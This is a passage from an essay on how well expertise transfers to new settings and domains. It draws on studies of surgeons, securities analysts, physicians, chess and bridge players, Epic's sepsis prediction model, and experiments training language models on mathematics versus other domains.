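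Huckman and Pisano then estimated how a patient's risk of death varied with the number of bypasses the surgeon had done in the previous three months. For an average patient, the risk was 1.8%. It was 0.34 percentage points lower if the surgeon had done about 18 more operations at the same hospital, or roughly 0.2 points lower for every ten. Doing ten more operations at other hospitals was associated with a fall of only 0.01 points, which could easily be chance. Both figures barely changed when Huckman and Pisano adjusted for the surgeon's and the hospital's earlier results.

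The estimate for other hospitals is imprecise because most surgeons did few operations elsewhere. But a direct comparison also favoured practice at the same hospital. If practice carried over fully, a gap this large would appear by chance about 3% of the time.

The main rival explanation is influence. A surgeon who brings a hospital many patients may get its best anaesthetists and nurses. Huckman and Pisano measured influence by the surgeon's share of all the bypasses at the hospital. When they allowed for it, the benefit of practice at the same hospital shrank from 0.33 to 0.26 points, and the gap between same-hospital and other practice became much less certain. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about 13% of the time. Huckman and Pisano accordingly call the evidence for familiarity with a hospital's staff and equipment preliminary in the abstract of their 2006 article (quoted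 in Healthcare Economist, 2009). Good results may also attract patients. Measuring practice by the previous quarter's operations reduces this problem, but a surgeon may still be busy at a hospital because of years of good results there.

One surgeon's death rate was 0.7% at one hospital (1 of 143 patients) and 6.8% at another (5 of 74), and the second rate was still five times as high after adjustment. Huckman and Pisano picked this surgeon because the contrast was so stark, and it rests on only a few deaths.

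The typical effect was much smaller. By their estimate, a surgeon with an adjusted death rate of 3.00% who did 60% of operations at one hospital and 40% at another could lower that rate to 2.68% by doing them all at the first. If all such surgeons did this, about 12 fewer patients would die in Pennsylvania each year, out of 598. Surgeons who worked at several hospitals had an average adjusted death rate of 3.35%, compared with 3.01% for the others, but this difference could be due to chance.

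Huckman and Pisano tested only the benefit of a few additional recent operations. Surgeons also bring what they learned in medical school and up to seven years of further training to every hospital, so most of their skill may carry over.

### Star analysts who change firms

Securities analysts at investment banks study the companies in one industry and advise clients on those companies' shares. In *The Risky Business of Hiring Stars* (2004), Groysberg, Nanda and Nohria followed 1,052 star analysts at 78 American banks from 1988 to 1996. They defined stars as analysts ranked among the top four in an industry by the magazine *Institutional Investor*. Less than 5% of all analysts met that definition in 1996. Stars who changed banks usually kept the same industry, clients and city, so the main change was the employer.

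In the year after changing employers, 46% of the analysts did poorly. Performance fell by about 20% on average and was still below its old level five years later. Yet 85% of the people the researchers interviewed on Wall Street thought an analyst's performance didn't depend on the employer.

In *Can They Take It With Them?*, Groysberg, Lee and Nanda (2008) found that performance fell most for analysts who went to a weaker firm or moved alone. Those who moved between equally strong firms did worse for two years. Those who went to a stronger firm, or took colleagues with them, had no significant decline.

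How long a star analyst's performance suffered also depended on the new job. Groysberg and Lee (2009), in *Hiring Stars and Their Colleagues*, found that stars hired to strengthen a bank's existing business performed worse only in the short term. Those hired to start something new performed worse in both the short and long term, although those who brought colleagues could preserve some of their performance.

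Some of what the analysts lost was clearly help from assistants. One who left Merrill Lynch for a smaller bank told Groysberg and colleagues about spending three days getting information from a company, a task that would have taken an assistant at Merrill less than an hour. This account gives no evidence that the analyst had become worse at judging the information.

Luck could explain part of the fall. People often reach the top of a ranking in an unusually good year, and their next year is likely to be more ordinary whether they move or not. Banks may also hire stars at their peak. But fading luck should hurt analysts equally whether they move to a stronger or a weaker firm, and the results differed. It should also hurt stars who bring their colleagues. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain the whole pattern, though it can't be dismissed. Only 18% of the analysts moved from a smaller bank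 to one of the six biggest, and a real decline is harder to detect in a small group. Analysts also chose their moves, so a star whose colleagues are willing to follow may differ from one who leaves alone, and a bank that hires a whole team may give it more support.

A larger problem is that the ranking measures more than accuracy. Professional investors vote on the analysts' earnings estimates, choice of stocks, industry knowledge and written reports, but also on service and accessibility, and the magazine gives more weight to the votes of larger firms. A bank with a good sales team could therefore improve an analyst's rank without improving the forecasts. Groysberg and colleagues cite several studies in which ranked analysts forecast more accurately than unranked ones, which supports using the ranking to identify good analysts. But an analyst could lose votes after a move and still forecast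 as accurately as before, so the 20% doesn't measure lost accuracy.

### Specialists and other specialists' cases

The surgeons and analysts did familiar work in a new place, but a physician who sees a patient from another specialty has a different problem to solve. Hashem, Chi and Friedman (2003), in *Medical errors as a result of specialization*, gave four cases each to 32 board-certified physicians from four branches of internal medicine and analysed their reasoning as they worked. The physicians tended to "pull" cases towards their own specialty, thinking of more possible diagnoses inside it than outside it and giving those diagnoses higher probabilities.

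Such a habit may work well in the physician's own clinic. Suppose that a symptom is three times as common in people with heart disease as in people without it. In a heart clinic where half the patients have heart disease, a patient with the symptom has a 75% chance of having the disease. In a general clinic where one patient in ten has it, the same symptom means a 25% chance. A cardiologist who still says 75% there will have an expected Brier score of

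0.25 × 0.75 + (0.75 − 0.25)² = 0.19 + 0.25 = 0.44

Someone who always said 50% would score 0.25. The cardiologist understands the symptom but applies the base rate from the wrong clinic. This would be negative transfer, although Hashem, Chi and Friedman's results don't show that base rates are the cause.

The physicians worked on prepared cases, so the experiment can't show how often this tendency leads to the wrong treatment in a hospital, where tests and colleagues may correct it. There were only 128 readings, and four cases are little evidence about any one physician, since accuracy varies a good deal from case to case. The tendency also doesn't imply that a specialist is less accurate than a generalist on the same patient, because a specialist could lean too far towards familiar diseases and still know more than the generalist about the others.

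### Separating the person from the team

Surgeons' working records are more persuasive than a test in which mistakes have no consequences, because they count real deaths, which surgeons have every reason to avoid. But nobody randomly assigned surgeons to hospitals or decided at random which analysts would change banks, and the records reflect the team and tools as well as the person. A surgeon may be just as skilled at a second hospital and still lose more patients because the nurses are unfamiliar.

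This distinction may not matter much to a patient or an employer. A bank that hires an analyst wants to know how well the analyst will do there, and a record from a better-equipped bank is likely to overstate it. But the distinction is essential to the claim that expertise is domain-bound, because losing help is different from losing skill. The records of analysts who moved with colleagues suggest that teams matter. Laboratory experiments can keep the team and tools constant and change only the task.

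Comparing accuracy between settings is simpler for software than for people, because a hospital can install an exact copy of a program, while fatigue or resentment of new colleagues can affect a person's work. If the program's measured accuracy changes, the cause must be the patients, the data, how staff use it or how researchers score it.

### The first Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe response to infection in which organs stop working properly. Early treatment saves lives, but the condition is hard to recognize as it develops. Epic Systems, which sells medical record software, offers a program that repeatedly scores each patient's risk and alerts staff when the score is high. According to Healthcare Innovation, Epic based the first version on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Hundreds of American hospitals then adopted it.

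Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83 for telling patients with sepsis from those without it. AUC works like the 0.5-to-1 measure of discrimination used for Tetlock's nuclear forecasts.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the program on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan and found an area under the curve of 0.63. At the alert setting they examined, it flagged 18% of hospitalizations but missed 67% of the 2,552 sepsis cases. Only about 12% of the alerts were for patients with sepsis. The program did identify 183 patients with sepsis (7% of the cases) who hadn't received antibiotics in time.

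Both the new hospital and a harder test contributed to the fall from Epic's figure to 0.63. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician acted. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to that of federal health agencies and removed alerts that came after a clinician had already intervened. One of them, Karandeep Singh, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition. Comparing the two figures can't show how much of the fall came from the new patients and how much from the harder test.

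Epic replied, in a statement quoted by Healthcare IT News, that a higher alert threshold would reduce false alarms and suit physicians and nurses better. This is a fair answer to the complaint about too many alerts, but it doesn't explain the low AUC, because AUC measures how well the program ranks patients across all thresholds.

External validations cited in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gave AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, the top of Epic's own range. *Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance* (2023) compared nine hospitals in one network and found some of the reasons. The program did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several conditions, Michigan Medicine reports. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* describes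 another Michigan study, in which the program did no better than a coin toss when it had only data from before tests or treatment. This suggests that it had partly relied on signs of the doctors' suspicions.

### The second version at four health systems

Epic released a second version in 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes the main changes. The first version combined its information using the same fixed weights in every hospital. The second uses a more flexible model, trains on a standard clinical definition of sepsis and adjusts to each hospital's past patients.

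*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the model on 227,091 encounters at four American health systems. To compare the systems, the researchers found the alert threshold at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases in each one.

| Health system | AUC | Threshold that catches 60% of cases | Share of alerted patients with sepsis | Share of all patients with sepsis |
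|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 4.1% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 6.4% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 3.5% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 1.8% |

This time the company's own figure, an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86, held up well. Michigan's result was just below that range, and two systems' results were above it. On the same patients, the first version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, so the gap between the best and worst health systems shrank from 0.19 to 0.10 with the new version. Local adjustment may be responsible, but Epic also changed the type of model and the definition of sepsis, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of local adjustment.

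The alert thresholds varied more. A patient with a score of 20 would have set off an alert at Michigan but not at the other three. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, the program would have caught fewer than 60% of Michigan's cases. A hospital can't safely copy another hospital's threshold, even if the program ranks patients well in both.

Most alerts can be wrong even when the AUC is high. MetroHealth had the best AUC, but only one in five patients who triggered an alert had sepsis, because the condition was rare there. Oregon had a lower AUC but a larger share of correct alerts, because sepsis was more than three times as common there.

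Some of the variation probably reflects how hard the patients were to assess. The Michigan and Oregon hospitals were all large academic centers, which treat many complicated cases. At Emory and MetroHealth, more of the sepsis began in the emergency department, where it may be easier to predict. As with the emergency physicians who read children's X-rays, a lower score can mean that the cases were harder for everyone. The researchers didn't have doctors score the same patients, but they did repeat the evaluation with the cut-off set at the moment a clinician first ordered antibiotics or a relevant test. The AUC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, so the second version wasn't merely relying on what doctors had already ordered.

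The results may still be too favourable. The program gives no reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis before one was available. These patients made up 10% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30% at Michigan. The program was also already in use, and an alert could have led doctors to order the cultures and antibiotics that the researchers used to identify suspected infection. The recorded rate of sepsis didn't change after the program was introduced, which makes a large distortion less likely.

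The results show that Epic's method can produce a useful program for a new hospital when it is trained on that hospital's records. They don't show how accurate an unadjusted copy would be, because every health system in the study had adjusted the program to its own patients beforehand. Analysts who moved between equally strong firms also adapted, though more slowly, and by the third year they performed as well as those who had stayed. The first sepsis model couldn't adapt, because its weights stayed the same however long a hospital used it.

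Both versions are specialized prediction programs, unlike the language models behind chatbots, so their record is evidence of how well a narrow skill carries over to new patients, not to a new subject. Wong and colleagues advise hospitals to test the program on their own patients and note that many install such tools without doing so. By August 2025, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, according to Epic, while more than 100 organizations still used the first.

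## Experiments on whether trained skill transfers

Psychologists have tested chess players, bridge players and scientists in experiments that change only the task. AI researchers now run similar experiments on language models, training a model in one domain and testing it in others.

### Chess positions with and without familiar patterns

In a 1973 study, William Chase and Herbert Simon showed players a chessboard for five seconds and asked them to rebuild the position from memory. When the position came from a real game, a master put back far more pieces than a beginner. When the pieces stood on random squares, the master did no better. Chase and Simon concluded that masters recognize familiar groups of up to five or six pieces, known as chunks, and can remember a whole position as a handful of these, rather than having better memories in general.

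Placing chess pieces at random removes only the familiar patterns, and later experiments found that masters keep a small advantage on such boards. In Chase and Simon's experiment, the master's whole advantage seemed to disappear, but they tested only three players, too few to detect a small advantage.

Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet combined studies of experts' memory for random material from their own field. According to the Psychonomic Society's *Chunks amidst the ruins of Giuoco Pianissimo*, the correlation between skill and recall was 0.42 for games, 0.36 for programming and 0.69 for music. The correlations for sports (0.30) and other fields (0.24) were not statistically significant. Music probably stands out because it is hard to make completely random. Random chess positions also contain a few small patterns by chance, and masters can spot more of them because they know more patterns.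 Their advantage in recalling random positions may therefore also come from chess knowledge rather than a better memory.

In *Specialization effect and its influence on memory and problem solving*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2009) tested how well chess players remembered positions and found good moves. The players were about equally strong but specialized in different openings, the first moves of a game. On positions from their own openings, they performed about as well as players one standard deviation stronger. One player's unfamiliar opening could be another's specialty, so their better performance on familiar openings doesn't simply mean that those positions were easier.

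A standard deviation is about 200 points on the Elo scale, the usual rating system for chess. Against an opponent rated 200 points lower, a player can expect to win this share of the points:

1 / (1 + 10^(−200/400)) = 0.76

That is a large difference between two good players, but it is small compared with the gap between a grandmaster and a beginner. A grandmaster in an unfamiliar opening would play roughly like a master, who can still beat nearly everyone. Most of a strong player's skill therefore carries over to other openings, and only the last step, from master to grandmaster, depends on specializing in the opening.

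Familiar patterns can also hurt performance. In *Inflexibility of experts--reality or myth?* (2008), chess players tried to solve problems that had a familiar solution and a better but less familiar one. The familiar solution kept even experts from finding the better one, and they did about as well as players three standard deviations weaker. The effect was smaller in stronger players. The experimenters chose problems to mislead players, so the result doesn't show how often this happens in a normal game. Still, it is a clear case of negative transfer within the experts' own field.

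### Bridge with different rules

Peter Frensch and Robert Sternberg changed the rules of bridge in experiments they published in 1989. Some changes were superficial, such as new names for the suits, while others altered the structure of the game. Normally, the player who wins a round plays first in the next, but under one new rule, the player of the lowest card did. New names caused little trouble, but the structural changes hurt experts more than novices, at least at first.

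Good players plan several rounds ahead, and the new rule made those plans wrong, so their play suffered more than that of novices who don't plan. But the experts started from a higher level, so they didn't necessarily end up worse than the novices. Anyone choosing a partner for the altered game would want to know which group played better under the new rule, rather than which group's play declined more.

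### Scientists with someone else's problem

Recognizing recurring patterns helps in games, but scientists often work on unsolved problems, which may leave more room for general skills. Schunn and Anderson (1999), in *The Generality/Specificity of Expertise in Scientific Reasoning*, describe two earlier tests of this idea before reporting their own.

In 1983 James Voss and colleagues asked people to imagine that they ran the Soviet ministry of agriculture and had to improve poor harvests. Political scientists, whether they specialized in the Soviet Union or in other regions, spent a long time identifying the problem, then proposed a few broad solutions. Chemistry professors spent little time on the problem itself and proposed many concrete solutions, much like undergraduates taking a course on Soviet policy. Only the Soviet specialists supported their solutions with long chains of argument.

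The chemists' scientific training didn't seem to help them. Schunn and Anderson point out that the chemists may have had the necessary skills but lacked the knowledge to use them. The experiment also measured how people reasoned, not whether their plans would have worked.

Ten years later, Jan Maarten Schraagen asked psychologists to design a study of what people taste when they drink Coca-Cola. Those from other branches of psychology worked as systematically as the specialists in taste and the other senses. But specialists rated the non-specialists' designs much lower, because many were logical yet unlikely to work in practice.

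Schunn and Anderson wanted to separate knowledge of a topic from general skill in designing experiments. They chose a problem from memory research: why people remember material better when they space out their study. One theory was that spaced study links the material to more varied circumstances, so at least one is likely to resemble the test. The other was that the mind retains things longer when they recur after long gaps. Participants tested these theories on a computer, which let them vary six features of an experiment and then showed simulated results. The results contradicted the first theory and mostly fitted the second.

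Schunn and Anderson studied four memory researchers, six psychologists from other fields and 30 undergraduates. They wrote each skill as an if-then rule to predict whether it would carry over. If the rule required facts about memory research, they classed the skill as specific to that field. This gave them ten general skills and three specific ones. The method lets researchers set the boundary of a domain before they see where people fail.

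The results matched the predictions well. On the specific skills, the memory researchers did far better than everyone else, and the other psychologists did no better than the students. On the general skills, the two groups of psychologists did equally well, and both did far better than the students. For example, all ten psychologists referred to the theories when they designed their first experiment. Among the students, 64% of those with higher scores on a mathematics admissions test did so at any point, compared with 6% of the rest. Over a third of the students, but none of the psychologists, judged at least one theory purely on their own opinions.

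However, good method didn't always lead to the right answer. All four memory researchers rejected the false theory, but far fewer of the other participants did, including the other psychologists. These psychologists knew how to run a fair test, but not which comparisons would be most informative in memory research.

The fields were also close. Social psychologists and memory researchers ask different questions but analyse data in similar ways. The chemists in Voss's experiment were working much further from their own field. Students' test scores were only weakly related to their general skills overall, which suggests that the psychologists' advantage came more from training than from intelligence. But the study can't separate these influences well, because it had only ten psychologists, all of whom were older than the students and had far more schooling.

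### Training that is supposed to improve the mind

According to a theory by Mark Singley and John Anderson, a skill transfers to a new task to the extent that the two tasks share components. But even when tasks do share components, people often fail to use what they know. *Seeing Deep Structure From the Interactions of Surface Features* (2020) describes the typical finding that students who have solved one problem usually can't solve another with the same underlying structure if it looks different on the surface.

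In *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (2017), Sala and Gobet also combined studies of whether training in chess, music or working memory (the ability to keep information in mind while using it) improves seemingly unrelated abilities. The benefits were small on average, and smaller in better studies. They were close to zero when the comparison group also did something new and engaging. Much of the apparent benefit probably came from the excitement of a new activity or from the teachers' expectations.

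These results are evidence against the idea that learning one demanding skill makes people better at thinking in general. Habits such as testing a theory against evidence carried over between branches of psychology, but chess lessons seem to do little to improve children's mathematics. Most participants were children or beginners, so the studies don't show how accurate an established expert would be in a new field.

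### Training a language model only on mathematics

Researchers can copy a language model exactly, train one copy and compare it with the original. This avoids the problem that people who choose to study chess may already differ from people who don't. Most of these experiments use either reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own scored answers, or supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which it learns to reproduce worked solutions, usually from a stronger model.

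In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 publicly available models that were strong in mathematics. Most models' gains did not carry over to other subjects, though models trained with reinforcement learning tended to do better. Because these models differed in many ways, the researchers also ran a controlled experiment with Qwen3-14B-Base, a model with about 14 billion parameters from the Chinese company Alibaba. They trained one copy with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems and another on a larger model's solutions to the same problems. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers on four tests of each kind.

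| Type of test | Before training | After worked solutions | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Science, coding, planning and medicine | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Conversation, instructions and common sense | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

The paper prints 60.0 instead of 51.0 for reinforcement learning in the second row, but its four scores average 51.0.

Reinforcement learning on mathematics improved all three averages, but the transfer may be less broad than that suggests, because much of the gain in the second row comes from a single planning test, on which the model's score rose from 10.7 to 65.4. Without that test, the average rose from 36.6 to 46.2 with reinforcement learning and only to 37.5 with worked solutions. Coding improved from 29.7 to 40.6 with reinforcement learning but fell to 21.9 with worked solutions. On medical questions, reinforcement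 learning raised the score from 37.6 to 40.2. This counts against the claim that skill follows feedback, but the gain is small.

Huan and colleagues also calculate a "Transferability Index", which is the average percentage improvement in the other subjects divided by the average percentage improvement in mathematics. The index can be misleading, so a fair comparison needs the actual scores. A third copy, trained on shorter worked solutions, has an index of 741.5 for the tests in the second row, while the copy trained with reinforcement learning has 79.6. Yet the third copy averaged 45.2 on those tests, lower than the reinforcement learning copy. Its index is high mainly because its mathematics improved so little.

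To look for an explanation, the researchers examined the models' internal activity and word probabilities. Reinforcement learning changed both less than training on worked solutions did. On mathematics problems, reinforcement learning mainly affected words that organize an argument, such as "But" and "So", while training on worked solutions affected many words unrelated to the task. This fits the idea that reinforcement learning changes how a model uses its knowledge and leaves most of that knowledge unchanged, but it doesn't prove that this is why the scores were better.

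Other studies found less transfer. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on mathematics led to only marginal gains in coding and science, and made larger models worse at logic puzzles. In *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025), reinforcement learning damaged other skills less than training on worked solutions did, but it produced limited gains outside mathematics.

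### Training on six domains

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, collected 92,000 problems from mathematics, coding, science, logic, simulation and tables. The simulation problems involve predicting a computer program's output or working out its input. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train separate copies of two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, each on 3,000 problems from one domain, and then tested every copy on all six domains.

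The models improved at mathematics, coding and science even when the training problems came from another domain. They improved much less at logic, simulation and working with tables unless they trained on those domains directly. According to the researchers, this is probably because the models had already seen a great deal of mathematics, code and science in their first stage of training, so almost any practice in reasoning could bring out that knowledge. Logic puzzles were less familiar, so the models had to learn more from scratch.

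Training can produce a narrow skill, as results on zebra puzzles show. The solver of a zebra puzzle must find the arrangement that satisfies a set of clues, such as who lives next to whom. On a scale with partial credit up to 100, two 7-billion-parameter models trained mainly on mathematics scored 1.0 and 0.6. A model of the same size trained on all six domains scored 39.4. The larger mathematics models did no better, scoring 0.5 and 1.2, while the larger six-domain model scored 45.2.

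Training on harder mathematics problems can also improve a model's mathematical skill while weakening its coding. The smaller model scored 21.7 on a difficult mathematics contest when trained on harder mathematics, compared with 15.8 when trained on a normal mixture. But its score on HumanEval, a fairly easy coding test, was 73.1 instead of 82.3.

Newer experiments with smaller models find a similar pattern. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters improved at mathematics after training on any of four domains, but its performance on logic and on puzzles depended mostly on training data from the same domain. In *Transferability for General Reasoning*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models on 1,000 problems from one domain at a time. Training on tables raised simulation scores by 14.6 percentage points, while training on mathematics raised them by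 5.0. Mathematics was among the least useful training domains for improving performance in the others.

Training in many fields therefore improves a model's mathematics, but training on mathematics may do little for other fields. This matters for trust because developers do much of their reinforcement learning on mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and a model's progress there may be weak evidence of progress elsewhere. The same may be true of checkable tasks in general. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) finds that training on ordinary chat requests, with a second model scoring the answers, improved mathematics and coding almost as much as training on mathematics did. But when the rewards came from an automatic check, open-ended answers soon stopped improving, whatever requests the model trained on.

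Training on a mixture of domains usually works best. Yang and colleagues found that random sampling from all six domains gave better results in every domain than training on any single one. They then developed a method that favours domains where training also seems to help the others, which raised average accuracy by a further 1.6 to 2.8 points over the alternatives.

### Are worked solutions really worse?

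Results like those of Huan and colleagues led to a popular saying that reinforcement learning generalizes while SFT memorizes. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) objects that Huan and colleagues trained their models only briefly, and that many comparisons test whether a model keeps its old abilities instead of whether it gains new ones. Much of the difference between the two methods in Huan and colleagues' table reflects the loss of old abilities. Training on worked solutions more than halved the average score for conversation, instructions and common sense, but it raised the mathematics score almost as much as reinforcement learning did.

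Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, found that the usual comparison is unfair in another way. In reinforcement learning, a model might make eight attempts at each problem, while the copy trained on worked solutions sees only one per problem. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on twelve other kinds of task. Reinforcement learning raised the average score on these tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. Training on one worked solution per problem did less well. When they supplied about 138,000 solutions, matching the number of attempts used in reinforcement learning, the two methods did about equally well. The best mixture of solutions did better than reinforcement learning.

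About 98,000 of these solutions had the wrong final answer, yet including them helped. Hou and colleagues suggest they still contained correct steps. Larger collections also covered more of the rare solution methods, and models used these methods to answer questions outside mathematics. A person who has seen many approaches may likewise be better prepared for an unfamiliar problem than someone who has practised only one approach.

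However, 90% of the solutions in the best mixture came from a model that had already been through reinforcement learning. The experiment shows that worked solutions can pass on the benefits of reinforcement learning, and even add to them, but not that developers could skip reinforcement learning altogether.

The choice of model may affect transfer as much as the training method. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-14B and Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tests one improved while the other got worse. Training on worked solutions made Gemma worse at everything outside mathematics, perhaps because the solutions came from another Qwen model and suited Gemma less well. Training on mathematics may therefore improve one model's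 coding but not another's.

### New skill or existing ability

A language model has already been trained on text about mathematics, medicine and bridge before any of these experiments begin, whereas a chess master knows little about bridge before learning to play it. If the model's medical score rises after training on mathematics, it may have learned a general skill, or it may have become better at using medical information from its earlier training.

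Some of the gains may be even less than that. Hou and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-7B scored 9.2% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, which is about what guessing would give. It scored 45.7% after reinforcement learning on mathematics. After training on one worked solution per problem from a stronger model, the score was 1.1%, far below guessing. The scoring program probably couldn't find an answer in the expected form, so part of the difference between 1.1% and 45.7% may come from how the models presented their answers. In *When Domains Interact*, training on mathematics raised the score on GPQA, a science test that normally has four options per question, from 10.7% to 19.6%, both below the 25% that guessing would give. Such results can exaggerate both transfer and forgetting.

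Researchers can also look for existing ability by giving a model many attempts at each problem. If each attempt has a probability p of success, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^N

A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. If training raises its success rate per attempt to 50%, the model may seem to have learned to solve a problem that it could already solve occasionally. Cheng, Huang and colleagues often found that training made a model more likely to succeed on its first attempt but reduced the share of problems it could solve in 1,024 attempts, especially in mathematics. In these cases, training seems to have made some existing solutions more common and others rarer.

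One exception is the planning task BoxNet, where reinforcement learning on mathematics raised Qwen's success on the first attempt from 3.8% to 9.9%. The share of problems it solved within 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51%. The second increase is better evidence of a new ability, though a model may already have an ability that succeeds too rarely to show up in even a thousand attempts.

The researchers compared the strategies in 16 answers to each of 240 questions before and after training. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. About 13% of the answers after training used a strategy that hadn't appeared in the earlier sample for the same question.

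They also give a mathematical model of how this could help in some fields and do damage in others. In its simplest form, training keeps only the strategies that best suit the training problems, and the model goes on choosing among these in the same proportions as before. Suppose that a model approaches a new task with strategy A half the time, B 30% of the time and C 20% of the time, and that training on mathematics keeps only A and B. If A is the only strategy that works on the new task, the success rate rises from 50% to

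0.5 / (0.5 + 0.3) = 62.5%

If only C works, it falls from 20% to zero. The model has learned nothing new in either case. Real training is more complicated, but the example shows how the same training can improve performance in one field and reduce it in another.

### People and models compared

Both people and models can apply a familiar method where it doesn't belong. *Gym-V* (2026) tested models that can process images on several games. Training on FrozenLake, in which the player crosses a grid without falling into holes, slightly reduced the score on 2048, a game of sliding and combining numbers. The paper attributes the drop to a default strategy that works in one game but not in another. The chess experts who missed the best solution and the bridge experts who planned for the old rules made much the same mistake.

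Surface differences seem to matter less for models than for people, who often fail to notice that two problems have the same structure if the stories are different. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) studied which kind of training best prepares language models that carry out tasks in simulated environments for new environments. Training environments with more information to process and more complex planning were better preparation, and these features mattered more than realism or a superficial resemblance to the new environment.

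Games may also help models more than they help children. *Play to Generalize* (2025) found that training a 7-billion-parameter model on simple arcade games such as Snake made it better at mathematics questions with pictures. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) found that further training on puzzles alone let a model solve more hard mathematics problems when it had several attempts. Planning and checking seem to have carried over. Chess lessons don't seem to do the same for children, but the models had already been trained on a great deal of mathematics and needed only to use it better, while a child in a chess class may never have learned the mathematics in the test.

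People can usually learn a new skill without losing an old one. A cardiologist who takes up bridge doesn't become worse at reading heart scans. But when Huan and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on worked mathematics solutions, its score for following instructions fell from 69.2 to 42.3. Anyone who relied on the earlier score would have greatly overestimated how well the new version followed instructions.

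## Whether accuracy in one domain is correlated with accuracy in another

People choosing a finished AI system can usually compare its scores on familiar tasks with those of rival systems. They need to know whether systems that do better on familiar tasks also tend to do better on new ones. Researchers can test this by scoring many people or models in several domains and correlating the scores. This differs from an experiment that measures how training in mathematics affects one model's coding.

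A correlation of 1 means scores in the two domains lie on a rising straight line when plotted against each other, so each score predicts the other exactly. At 0, a straight line doesn't help predict one score from the other. At −1, the best performers in one domain are the worst in the other.

Twelve domains give 66 correlations, so researchers usually look for a summary. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of the scores that accounts for as much of the variation between people as possible. Factor analysis does something similar but counts only the variation that tests share. Suppose that k tests all correlate with one another at r. The first component then accounts for this share of the variation:

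(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

For twelve unrelated tests, the share is 1/12, or 8%. For twelve tests that correlate at 0.5, it is 54%.

### General ability in people

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others. He proposed that a single general ability, now called g, explained this pattern. According to Ilić and Gignac's *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2024), people's scores on varied mental tests correlate at about 0.45 to 0.50 on average, and a general factor accounts for 40–50% of the variation in scores.

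Psychologists still disagree about why scores on different tests correlate. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) contrasts Spearman's idea of a general ability (g), a kind of "mental energy", with Godfrey Thomson's theory that each test draws on a sample of many small processes. Any two samples overlap, so any two tests would correlate even if no general ability existed. Both theories fit the same correlations, but Spearman's implies that g should help with any unfamiliar task, while Thomson's implies that old scores are informative only if the new task draws on the same processes.

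General ability (g) also predicts education and job performance, but it isn't expertise. Someone with high g may know nothing about medicine or law, even if they could learn either quickly.

### Physicians and the next case

Research on medical diagnosis seems to contradict Spearman. In the early 1970s, groups at Michigan State University and McMaster University watched experienced physicians and students examine people trained to act as patients. At Michigan State the participants thought aloud, while at McMaster they explained their thinking afterwards with the help of a video. Norman (2005), in *Research in clinical reasoning*, reports that people at every level worked similarly. Within a few minutes they thought of several possible diagnoses, then looked for information to confirm them or rule them out. The experts had better early ideas, but they didn't think of more possibilities or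 think of them faster.

In the Michigan research, the typical correlation between a physician's success on one case and on another was only 0.1 to 0.3, which suggests that this way of working is not a general skill. Arthur Elstein, who published the research with Lee Shulman and Sarah Sprafka in 1978, named this result content specificity. Researchers now often call it case specificity.

Knowledge of the particular disease can't fully explain differences in accuracy between cases, because *Clinical Reasoning*, a review of the field, finds little consistency even between cases with the same diagnosis. *How specific is case specificity?* (2006) analysed three Canadian examinations, each with about 35 written cases, taken by 6,342 graduating medical students in all. About 80% of the variation that made the results unreliable came from differences between questions about the same case, so a student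 could do well on one question about a patient and badly on the next.

Either the students' skill was extremely narrow or a single answer is a poor measure of it. Kreiter and Bergus, in *Case Specificity*, take the second possibility seriously, pointing out that measures of clinical skill contain a good deal of error and that psychologists have drawn conclusions from this error about how physicians reason.

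Averaging over cases reduces the error. If every pair of cases correlates at r, the average over n cases correlates with the average over n other cases at

nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

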